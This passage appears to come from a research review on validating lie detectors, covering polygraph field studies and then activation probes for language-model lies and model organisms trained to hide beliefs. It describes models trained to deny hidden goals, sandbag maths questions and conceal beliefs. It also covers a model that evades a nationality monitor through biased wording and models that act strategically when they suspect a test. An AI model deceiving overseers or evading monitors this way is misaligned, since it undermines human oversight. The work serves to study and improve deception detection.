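In *A Study of the Validity of Polygraph Examinations in Criminal Investigation* (1988), Raskin, Kircher, Honts and Horowitz tried to get more reliable labels. Using US Secret Service files, they accepted a confession only if physical evidence supported it, such as recovered money or printing plates for counterfeit notes. The original examiners correctly classified 91% to 96% of truthful answers and 85% to 95% of deceptive ones. Blind scorers did about as well on deceptive answers (84% to 94%) but worse on truthful ones (63% to 85%). Requiring physical evidence guards against false confessions, but the sample still leaves out guilty suspects who passed and were never questioned again.

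The gap between original and blind scorers suggests that the original examiners sometimes relied on what they knew about the case. Ruscio recounts how the television programme *60 Minutes* tested this in 1986. It asked three polygraph firms to investigate the fictitious theft of a camera from a magazine's office, and hinted to each that a different employee was the likely thief. Each firm identified the employee it had been told about.

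In a 1991 study with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, Patrick and Iacono looked for cases in which nobody confessed after the polygraph test but someone confessed later in the investigation. Blind scorers were right about only 57% of the innocent suspects. Patrick and Iacono couldn't estimate accuracy for guilty suspects because the police generally stopped looking for evidence once someone failed the test.

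Honts objects that some of the "innocent" suspects had been lying. According to a police examiner he consulted, one man failed a test about stealing a diamond ring, then admitted that he had sold the ring after his brother stole it. The researchers apparently counted him as truthful. If there were many such cases, the 57% figure is too low, but Honts couldn't obtain the files to check.

Another design uses pairs of people who contradict each other, so that exactly one must be lying. If both pass or both fail, the test was wrong about one of them, though nobody knows which. Honts and Thurber report that two such studies found accuracy in line with other research. Estimating accuracy from these pairs requires assumptions about how errors in the two tests are related, and an examiner who has just failed one person has a reason to pass the other.

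The most direct remedy is to keep the polygraph result from influencing the investigation. The National Research Council suggests filing polygraph results without acting on them, then determining guilt or innocence in the same way for everyone. It also suggests sending trained actors into real screening programmes as job applicants, some of them with something to hide. It found no field experiments of any kind in the polygraph literature. A study that withholds results is hardest to run at the agencies that trust the polygraph most, because they might consider withholding them unethical.

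The same bias could affect AI lie detection if developers investigate only the conversations that a detector flags. They could largely prevent it by also giving the investigators a random sample of unflagged conversations, without saying which ones were flagged.

### What the reviews concluded

Only 57 of the 194 studies that the National Research Council examined met its minimum standards and had usable data. Seven of the datasets came from the field, and their median AUROC was 0.89, close to the laboratory figure. The committee thought both figures were probably too high, so it didn't treat their agreement as confirmation. Medical tests usually perform worse in ordinary use than in early trials on clear-cut cases, and field studies of the polygraph also have the confession problem.

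The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least in people not trained to beat them. It couldn't say how much the research overstates accuracy. For employee screening, where spies are extremely rare, it expected that a test sensitive enough to catch most spies would implicate at least hundreds of innocent people for each spy.

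The 2021 meta-analysis reports a higher figure, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.91, and 59 of its datasets are newer than the 2003 review. But adding studies doesn't remove a bias that many of them share. Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in 2019 and found that the earlier conclusions still held, which seems right as far as the labels are concerned.

The committee also separated accuracy from usefulness. Suspects may confess during a polygraph test because they believe it works, and the committee found no evidence that a real polygraph elicits confessions more readily than a fake one. A high confession rate is therefore not evidence that the test detects lies.

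### Feigned illness

Psychologists face a similar choice when they validate tests for whether someone is faking illness to win compensation or avoid prison. In a simulation design, they ask healthy volunteers to fake symptoms and compare them with patients who answer honestly. The comparison group has to be patients, because a test that only separates fakers from healthy people might be detecting reported symptoms rather than faking. As with mock crimes, the researchers know for certain who is faking, but the volunteers have only a weak motive to succeed, and a volunteer with ten minutes to prepare may fake differently from someone who has rehearsed for months.

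In a known-groups design, psychologists identify real people who are faking by using evidence other than the test being validated. One source is a memory test with two options per question. Someone with no memory should get about half the answers right by guessing. On 50 questions, the chance of guessing 15 or fewer correctly is about 0.3%, so a score that low strongly suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. But this method finds only clumsy fakers, and a new test that does well on them may miss people who fake more carefully.

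Researchers want both designs because each can expose a weakness that the other misses. A test that works on volunteers but not on real fakers may be detecting bad acting. If it works only on known fakers, it may be detecting the crude exaggeration that got them caught. Good results in both designs are stronger evidence, unless both err in the same direction. That could happen here, since untrained volunteers and clumsy fakers may both be easier to catch than a skilled faker.

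## Scoring AI lie detectors on lies the model was told to tell

Researchers can stage a lie by a language model much as polygraph researchers stage a theft. They tell the model to lie, ask it a question it can otherwise answer correctly, and record its internal activity. Unlike with a human volunteer, they can also repeat the question under thousands of different instructions, or write an answer themselves and insert it as the model's own. These variations let them check whether a detector responds to lying or to something that usually accompanies it.

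### How a probe works

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each of its layers, it computes several thousand activations for every token. A probe turns these numbers into a score:

1. Researchers collect matched honest and dishonest texts and record the model's activations on them at one layer.
2. They fit a linear classifier, which finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for dishonest texts and low for honest ones.
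3. For a new response, they typically score each token and average the scores.
4. They set the alarm threshold on ordinary, harmless responses, usually so that 1% of them trigger a false alarm.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give its formula:

P(lie | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If h were (2, 1), w were (1.5, −1) and b were −0.5, the sum would be 1.5 and the estimated probability of a lie would be 0.82.

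What a probe learns depends on the paired texts used to train it. Many recent studies build on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They paired each simple factual statement with two instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one, and ignored the statement's last five tokens. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain why in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. If the text stops at "The blue whale is the", the model hasn't yet committed to "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't learn to tell true statements from false ones and has to learn the difference that the instruction makes. Ideally this is an intention to deceive, but it could also be the mere presence of a word like "deceptive" in the prompt.

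Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of the lies in a set of role-play scenarios, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the token scores, instead of averaging the scores within each response and finding the threshold that 1% of responses exceed. With the threshold set correctly, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

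Long responses dominate a pool of token scores. Suppose that 97 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all with low scores, and three have three tokens each, all with high scores. The high-scoring tokens make up 0.09% of the pool, so the 99th percentile lies among the low scores. A threshold there flags at least the three short responses, which is 3% of all responses instead of the intended 1%. Cooney and colleagues don't explain what made the difference in the real data. Since the corrected threshold catches fewer lies, though, the original one must have been lower, and its false-alarm rate must have been higher than the intended 1%.

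AUROC doesn't show how many lies a detector catches at a given threshold. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 on a set of 139 lies. At a threshold set on ordinary text, the probe caught none of them.

### Where the labels come from

To label a statement as a lie, researchers need to know what the model believes, which they infer from its answers to other prompts. Cooney and colleagues kept the trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question again, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with one that encouraged lying, for example through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They used 64 prompts of each kind and collected about 5,000 responses. They labeled the responses without using any detector, so detector errors didn't contaminate the labels.

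Probes do fairly well on instructed lies. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. Cooney's team also trained a probe on the activations at the model's answer to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", and its median was 0.82. Both probes tended to work better on more capable models. This trend may be specific to instructed lies, because more capable models probably lie more consistently when told to, which would make those lies easier to detect but not others.

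Reading the text often works better. Cooney and colleagues had another language model judge the transcripts, which included any chain of thought but not the instruction to lie. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.98 on GLM-5.1, a model that reasons in writing, but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not. Nobody had told the models to keep the lie out of their reasoning, so these results don't show how well such a judge would do against a model that hides its intentions.

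The labels can be wrong because the underlying questions are faulty. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses, includes multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and computing. If a model answers correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when the user mentions building a weapon, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. Cooney's team checked the underlying question set and found that roughly a third of the questions may have a wrong or ambiguous answer key. For responses from Llama 3.3 70B, the results of their automated check conflicted with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. A model is probably more likely to change its answer to an ambiguous question for reasons unrelated to lying, so these questions may be overrepresented among the supposed lies.

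### Fiction, changed beliefs and suspicion of a test

A model that gives a wrong answer because it was told to may not be lying, even if the answer key is correct, since it may regard the exchange as fiction. Smith and colleagues give an example from MASK, an honesty benchmark. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the model has reason to deny it. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied it, but also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering expression, as a novelist might, and a novelist who writes dialogue for a lying character isn't lying to the reader.

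Smith's team asked several Google models whether they would expect to encounter such prompts in real use. All except Gemma 3 rated most parts of MASK as much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. Because the question itself might make a model more likely to judge a prompt artificial, the team also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person most likely to write each prompt. It often guessed an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK prompts, but seldom for the real ones. These results show that the models can recognise the scenarios as artificial when asked. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that the models do so while playing the assigned role.

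A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. A benchmark that infers beliefs from neutral prompts would label Gemini's claim to be Qwen as a lie. But Gemini usually gave up this claim only when shown convincing evidence or given a prompt close to a jailbreak. The effect disappeared when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" or named an implausible character. In the MASK scenarios, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always restored its usual identity.

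If Gemini had only been obeying its instructions, it should have kept up the pretence in these other cases too. Smith and colleagues therefore think that the original prompt changed its belief. If they are right, a detector that treats "I am Qwen" as honest is correct, but the benchmark counts its answer as a miss.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Cooney and colleagues point out that some frontier models have already behaved strategically during evaluations. They warn that a model could tell easily detected lies during tests and save subtler ones for real use, and they know of no study that has looked for this in lie detection. Such lies may also be getting harder to catch in use. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems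 possible to monitor are weakening.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could distort the results even if the model has no plan to mislead its testers. Volunteers in a mock crime also know they are in an experiment, but the guilty and innocent groups both know it. Prompts that induce lying, however, are often stranger than prompts that encourage honesty, so a probe might separate lies from honest answers by how artificial the situation looks.

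### Putting true and false answers under the same prompt

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, avoid the dispute about what a model believes in character by changing the definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie. A model that plays a flat-earther and calls the Earth flat is therefore lying, however sincere the character. They defend this on safety grounds, because users see the same falsehood whatever the reason for it. The definition makes the labels much easier to check, but it also means that a detector that correctly follows a belief adopted in character counts as wrong.

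The team wrote prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Federation from *Star Trek*. The prompts described the persona ("You are a staunch flat-earther") but gave no instructions on how to answer. Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once truthfully as an assistant and once falsely as one of the personas. This produced 8,916 responses, and one of the researchers checked the labels and answers by hand.

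Most of the earlier probes did well on these responses, with AUROCs on Llama of 0.86 to 0.94. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a persona prompt, so a detector could get a perfect score by telling the prompts apart. The researchers removed this clue by inserting both answers after the same persona prompt. In one example, a "staunch conspiracy theorist" is asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The answer in one version is that the landing was real, and in the other that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

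When the same prompt came before both the true and the false answer, the AUROC of the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so that probe usually rated true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

Unnatural text alone can't explain the drop. The model would never have written the true answer in character, so the researchers also inserted both answers after the assistant prompt, where the false answer is the unnatural one. There, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.819.

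### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

When a model is prompted to play a conspiracy theorist, a true answer is less probable as text than a false one, contradicts the persona's beliefs and disobeys the prompt. Any of these differences could confound a probe, so von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each.

- **Likelihood.** The model plays a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, another wrong answer is much more probable than a right one.
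- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as (13) and the false one as [11].

The table gives the AUROCs on Llama for some of the earlier probes and a new one the team trained. An AUROC near 0 means the probe almost always rates the true answer as more deceptive.

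| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
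| Honest and dishonest replies in the same context (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Simple true and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe: simple statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance test was the hardest. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on it, and the exception ranked true and false answers backwards under the original prompts. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models to be honest, so a dishonest answer also violates what the model has learned to do. A probe may then learn to detect violations in general.

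Compliance can't fully explain the failures under the persona prompts, though. The DolusChat probe had the worst compliance score, yet it barely changed when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Results also vary between models, with the same DolusChat training data producing a compliance AUROC of 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 and 0.355 on Gemma 4. A probe that passes on one model therefore needs testing again on the next, even if its training data is the same.

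The new probe was also trained on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the model is told to answer "No" to everything and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" dishonest. The honest reply in these examples disobeys the instruction and is unlikely, so the probe can't identify honesty by detecting obedience or likelihood.

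The researchers designed this probe's training data to remove the likelihood and compliance confounds, so it is unsurprising that the probe passes those two tests. Its success with the personas is better evidence, because the training data contained none. Its AUROC was at least 0.900 on all three models, with either arrangement of prompts. It did worst on personas from fictional worlds, where its AUROC fell to 0.693 for a wizard from *Harry Potter* on Gemma 3 when both answers followed the persona prompt. The researchers suggest that models learn so much about these worlds that the fictional facts become entangled with the real ones.

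### One probe for several kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues doubt that a single probe can detect every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Across ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, the standard instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721.

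They also wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of these probes for each set raised the mean to 0.797. However, they chose each one by its score on the test data, and the best of many probes will score well partly by luck, so the figure is an upper limit on what matching could achieve with these probes. In further experiments on synthetic data, targeted probes often beat the standard one when the researchers knew the kind of deception in advance. They recommend that organisations choose probes to match the threats they expect, but this doesn't help with a model that deceives in an unexpected way.

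In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements covering five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but its AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on every kind of lie performed well on all of them.

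A probe can fail on a new kind of lie even if the model has a general signal for lying, because the probe's training data may be too narrow to find that signal. Ying's team found it by including labelled examples of sycophancy in the training data, so their result can't show that the probe would detect a kind of lie that nobody has labelled. The signal also changes as developers train the model further. Probes trained on factual statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama 70B, and 0.62 after further training turned it into a chatbot.

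Some apparent failures come from conflicting definitions of lying. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest, then supplied true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. Von Klinski and colleagues' definition would count the same statements as honest, so whether a probe classifies them correctly depends on which definition is used.

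The wording of the reply is another confound. In one part of Liars' Bench, models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they have already shown they can answer. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies there were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of its 2,000 honest responses. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without looking at the activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. They also tried 1,000 probes with random weights, and the best 2.5% scored about 0.926 or higher. An AUROC of 0.9 on this set is therefore very weak evidence that a probe detects lying.

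Keeping only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." removed the clue and left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these, the main detectors, based on honest and deceptive personas, scored between 0.71 and 0.72, within the range of the random probes. Another detector did better, scoring 0.793. It was trained to distinguish questions the model can answer from questions nobody can, with the same scripted denial after each. Its score is better evidence that it responds to what the model knows, but the lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so it may be responding partly to the topic. The same method failed on Gemma 3, though that test included only 34 lies.

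More complicated probes don't solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues tested several types on a Mistral model, and those trained on other kinds of lies all scored below chance on these denials, most of them far below. A probe trained on half of the set scored 0.94 or more on the other half. It may have found a clear sign of lying in the activations that the other probes missed, but if Mistral's lies are as stereotyped as Llama's, it could be detecting little more than their wording.

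Results also depend on the question the model is asked. Cooney and colleagues told a Qwen model the user's gender and instructed it to deny knowing it. The probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance, while the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. Under the shared persona prompts, both probes did badly, but the "Did you lie?" probe did worse.

### What a passed test rules out

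A failed confound test is strong evidence against a probe. A probe that rates a neatly formatted falsehood as more honest than a badly formatted truth can't be relied on where obedience and honesty conflict. It might still catch a model that deceives its developers against their instructions, because the probe reacts to disobedience. It would be more likely to miss a falsehood that the model was told to tell.

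Passing a test rules out only the explanation the test was built to expose. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe had a perfect AUROC under the original prompts. It also scored 1.000 on the likelihood and persona belief tests and 0.990 on the compliance test. But when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt, its AUROC was 0.171. Anyone relying on the three tests would have approved a probe that ranked most pairs of these true and false answers in the wrong order.

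Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find. One may be the difference between describing a belief and adopting it. The prompt about Nora tells the model it need not share Nora's view, while the conspiracy-theorist prompt asks it to take on the role. A model in that role might treat the true answer as the lie when asked "Did you lie?".

Another possibility is that the known confounds combine. A linear probe adds up its evidence. Suppose it gives an answer two points for being true and one point each for being probable, matching the persona's belief and following instructions. If a test makes only one of these three confounds favour the false answer and keeps the other two equal, the true answer scores two points and the false answer scores one. Under the persona prompt, all three favour the false answer, which scores three points to the true answer's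 two. The probe would therefore pass every separate test and fail the combined one, even without an undiscovered confound.

Researchers can test for this by varying the confounds together. Three confounds that can each favour the true or the false answer give eight combinations, and each further confound doubles the number. Testing every combination is manageable for short questions about arithmetic or geography, and a probe that passed them all would deserve more trust than one that passed three separate tests. It would still not have been tested against confounds that nobody had thought of.

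These experiments also depend on questions whose answers the researchers know and the model has no reason to hide under a neutral prompt. Questions about the model's own aims don't qualify, because a model that conceals an aim may conceal it under every prompt. To get labelled lies about a model's aims, researchers have to train the aim into the model themselves.

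## Training models to hide a belief and verifying that they hold it

Researchers use the term *model organism* for a language model that they have trained to have a specified hidden behaviour or belief, by analogy with biologists' fruit flies and mice. To test lie detectors, they want a model trained to say something other than what it believes. Its prompt contains no instruction to lie, so a detector can't succeed by reacting to one. The researchers also know what the model is hiding because they trained it to hide it.

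However, training directly shapes only what a model outputs, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may still believe that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, which would make its answer honest. Or it may have learned to answer "green" as a reflex, with no contrary belief. The answer is the same in all three cases, but a lie detector should flag only the first.

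### Reflexes and strategies

Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception from strategic deception, drawing on research on animals. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. This is conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. Smith and colleagues want researchers to test detectors on strategic deception, since a model capable of it might also get around ordinary safety tests.

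One way to tell whether a deceptive behaviour is a reflex or a strategy is to change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If a dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it is probably acting out of habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by editing its prompt, but some cases are hard to classify. In one experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got the information past the monitor. It might have planned this or just picked up a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues guess it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but say further investigation is needed to tell.

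Some researchers originally hoped that fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, would remove doubts about what a model believes. They can write documents from a fictional world in which some claim is true, train a model on them, and then treat the belief as known. But Slocum and colleagues found that this doesn't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible. Researchers therefore have to check for the belief with much the same methods they would use on any other model. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer rely on the simplest check, asking the model. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says.

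### What earlier model organisms show about belief

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms that other researchers released and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | Underperform unless the prompt contains a password | Only the behaviour itself |
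| Sandbagging Auditing Games | Underperform without a password, with other behaviours added as distractions | Only the behaviour itself |
| AuditBench | Show one of 14 hidden behaviours and don't confess | Only the behaviour itself |
| Taboo | Give hints to a secret word but never say it | The word never appears in the training data |
| Secret Side Constraint | Follow an encoded instruction but deny being able to decode it | The decoded instruction never appears in the training data |
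| Soft-Trigger | Underperform when the prompt contains a certain type of phrase | The test phrases never appear in the training data |
| Gender Secret | Assume that the user is a man or a woman but deny knowing | Answers to new questions fit the assumed gender |

Keeping a secret word, such as *gold*, out of the training data prevents a model from simply memorising it. But the model could still learn which hints to give without having anything like the belief that the secret word is *gold*.

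Many of these models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when asked about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its aims and training, and it gave four false confessions, including that it had a hidden objective. Another version, trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, denied having been trained to do so. It also said that it had a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. A false denial from such a model may be a mistake rather than a lie. This doesn't affect the AuditBench success rates in the first section, because those measure whether an investigator can find a behaviour, whatever the model believes about it.

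### Thirteen models with a scripted secret

Cooney and colleagues then trained their own model organisms from two versions of Qwen, a 27-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing. They chose seven hidden behaviours. Four resemble those in AuditBench, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety. Two are based on a belief that the user is female or male. The last is to make deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. One of the 14 combinations would not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 models. The researchers made them in five steps:

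1. They wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it.
2. They had another model write about 2,000 questions, some calling for the behaviour and some close to its limits, and added ordinary trivia.
3. They recorded Qwen's reasoning and answers under the system prompt.
4. They had a third model correct small departures from the intended behaviour.
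5. They removed the system prompt and trained Qwen on the corrected transcripts.

When a user asks the finished "female" model about their gender, the model writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it. It then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. To verify the belief, the researchers discarded lies whose accompanying reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

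This evidence is weaker than it seems because the system prompts also scripted the reasoning. The gender prompt instructed the model to reason explicitly that it knew the user's gender, and the training transcripts included that reasoning. A model could have learned to write those sentences by reflex, as it could the denial. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the written reasoning may not reflect the model's internal computation.

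They therefore looked for the belief in tasks unlike the training questions. One task was to translate into French a message about going to a bakery and being pleased with the trip. In French, the forms of "went" and "pleased" depend on the speaker's gender, and the "female" model chose the feminine *allée* and *contente*. Across such tasks, the gender models built on the older Qwen assumed the trained gender 60% of the time, and those built on the newer one did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new maths questions, some disguised as interview puzzles, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because it could often answer acceptably without using the belief.

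The 94% may be no better evidence than the 60% or 78%. It counts what the maths models wrote in their reasoning, which their training had scripted, so it could reflect a trained habit that generalises well rather than a belief. Choosing a feminine ending is harder to explain as a habit, particularly since a French translator who knows nothing about the speaker may default to the masculine. The researchers report no such tests for the four AuditBench-style behaviours, which account for seven of the 13 models.

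### How the detectors did

Cooney and colleagues ran four detectors on these models. Two were the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and the "Did you lie?" probe. A third classifies a statement using the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions asked after it. All three did much worse on trained lies than on instructed ones. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
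|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, but they missed most of the lies at the usual threshold, which allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses. If the false-alarm rate was also 1% on these questions, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 corresponds to catching about 5% of the lies, and 0.65 to about 31%.

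The "Did you lie?" probe had worked well when Qwen was only instructed to deny knowing the user's gender, so the training probably caused the probe's decline on the gender models. The other two detectors had already failed on the instructed version, so their failure may have more to do with this type of lie than with the training.

The fourth detector, a language model that judged the reasoning and the answer together, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this figure is inflated because they kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the belief. Suppose a model lies 100 times and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 cases. A judge that catches 57 of those and none of the other 40 has a sensitivity of 57%. If the researchers discard the 40, its measured sensitivity rises to 95%. Polygraph studies that include only suspects who confessed are biased in a similar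 way.

Later work shows that the activations contained more information about these lies than the earlier probes had used. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which end with a reply that contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. Their main probe reads six layers and many tokens at once. On the seven models built from the newer Qwen, it had a median AUROC of 0.94 in a test similar to Cooney and colleagues'.

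They also ran a harder test, comparing each model's denials of its own hidden goal with its honest denials of goals it didn't have. They removed the written reasoning before the probe read the activations. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the four AuditBench-style models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the gender models, and 0.63 for the maths model. A much simpler method, asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", did about as well overall. That suggests the models don't hide their secrets very thoroughly, a weakness Smith and colleagues had noted in models trained to lie.

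### Why the verification is partly circular

To label a denial as a lie, researchers have to show that the model believes the opposite, which is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that a test can include only models whose lies some method can already detect, at least in some setting. They tried to limit the problem by making the belief visible in the model's reasoning but not in its answer. A detector that reads only the answer then isn't given the reasoning that was used to label it.

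A detector can still do badly on such a test, as three of the four did, so the validation is only partly circular. But a high score applies only to models whose belief shows somewhere, because a model that conceals its belief everywhere is left out of the test. Cooney and colleagues also suggest that a belief one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect. If so, each extra check that a belief is real would make the test set easier and less like the cases that most worry safety researchers.

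Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe worked correctly on the maths model, because that model doesn't necessarily believe that it has a hidden goal when it denies having one. As evidence, they report that an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also did worst on these denials when used to detect lies. They also report that the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation already contained a maths question that the model had deliberately got wrong.

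They may be right, but this behaviour did best in the belief tests by Cooney and colleagues, with a transfer rate of 94%. If a detector's failure can count as evidence that the belief was missing, no result can count against the detector. The same difficulty arose with PCI scores in vegetative patients. The additional evidence is not decisive either. The oracle read activations from the same model on the same text, so it may have shared the probe's errors. The deliberate mistake may have made the model aware of its goal, as the researchers intended, or it may have made the probe's task easier, since the denial now conflicted with something in the conversation and the researchers had trained the probe on such conflicts.

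They also suggest a more mundane cause, that the probe may respond to differences in the wording of the models' reasoning. The maths model writes that it is "trained to" underperform, while the gender models write that they "know" the user's gender. This wording comes from the system prompts that Cooney and colleagues wrote.

### Three kinds of evidence for a belief

Cooney and colleagues group the evidence that a model holds a belief under behaviour, internal activity and how the belief was instilled. They don't consider any of these sufficient by itself.

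Behavioural evidence includes both the written reasoning and the French translations. It is most convincing when the task requires the model to apply the belief in a way that the training didn't cover. The test must also not supply the belief. Starting the model's answer with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but starting it with part of the belief may give the model the information being tested. Researchers can also reverse the training that taught a model to hide the belief, as long as the new training data doesn't teach it the belief again.

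Internal evidence could in principle reveal a belief that never affects behaviour. But if researchers verify beliefs with one probe and then test a similar probe on the same models, the labels are contaminated. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how strongly the compliance confound can affect probes trained only where the model is expected to tell the truth. When the task requires a lie on a yes-or-no question, the true answer and the prescribed one are opposites, so a probe that scores an AUROC of 0.3 for truth must score 0.7 for the prescribed answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth.

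Knowing what a model's prompt or training contained gives evidence about how a belief was instilled. This evidence is strong for famous facts that appear throughout the training data. For beliefs that researchers add later, Hollinsworth and colleagues require that the model do well on training data where it could do so only by adopting the belief. It is difficult to show that the model had no other way to do well. On transcripts like those of Cooney and colleagues, for example, a model could do well by learning what to write without adopting the belief.

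The strongest evidence that a model is lying would show that its belief has a known origin, affects unfamiliar tasks, and is active in the conversation where the model denies it. The gender models come closest, but their French translations show the belief in one conversation and their denials occur in another. Only the scripted reasoning connects the two.

### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much these doubts matter depends on what a lie detector is for. Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that detectors will be one useful tool among many for auditing models, and a strong hope that they will support confident claims about what a model believes. Under the strong hope, an auditor could, for example, say with at least 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a particular goal.

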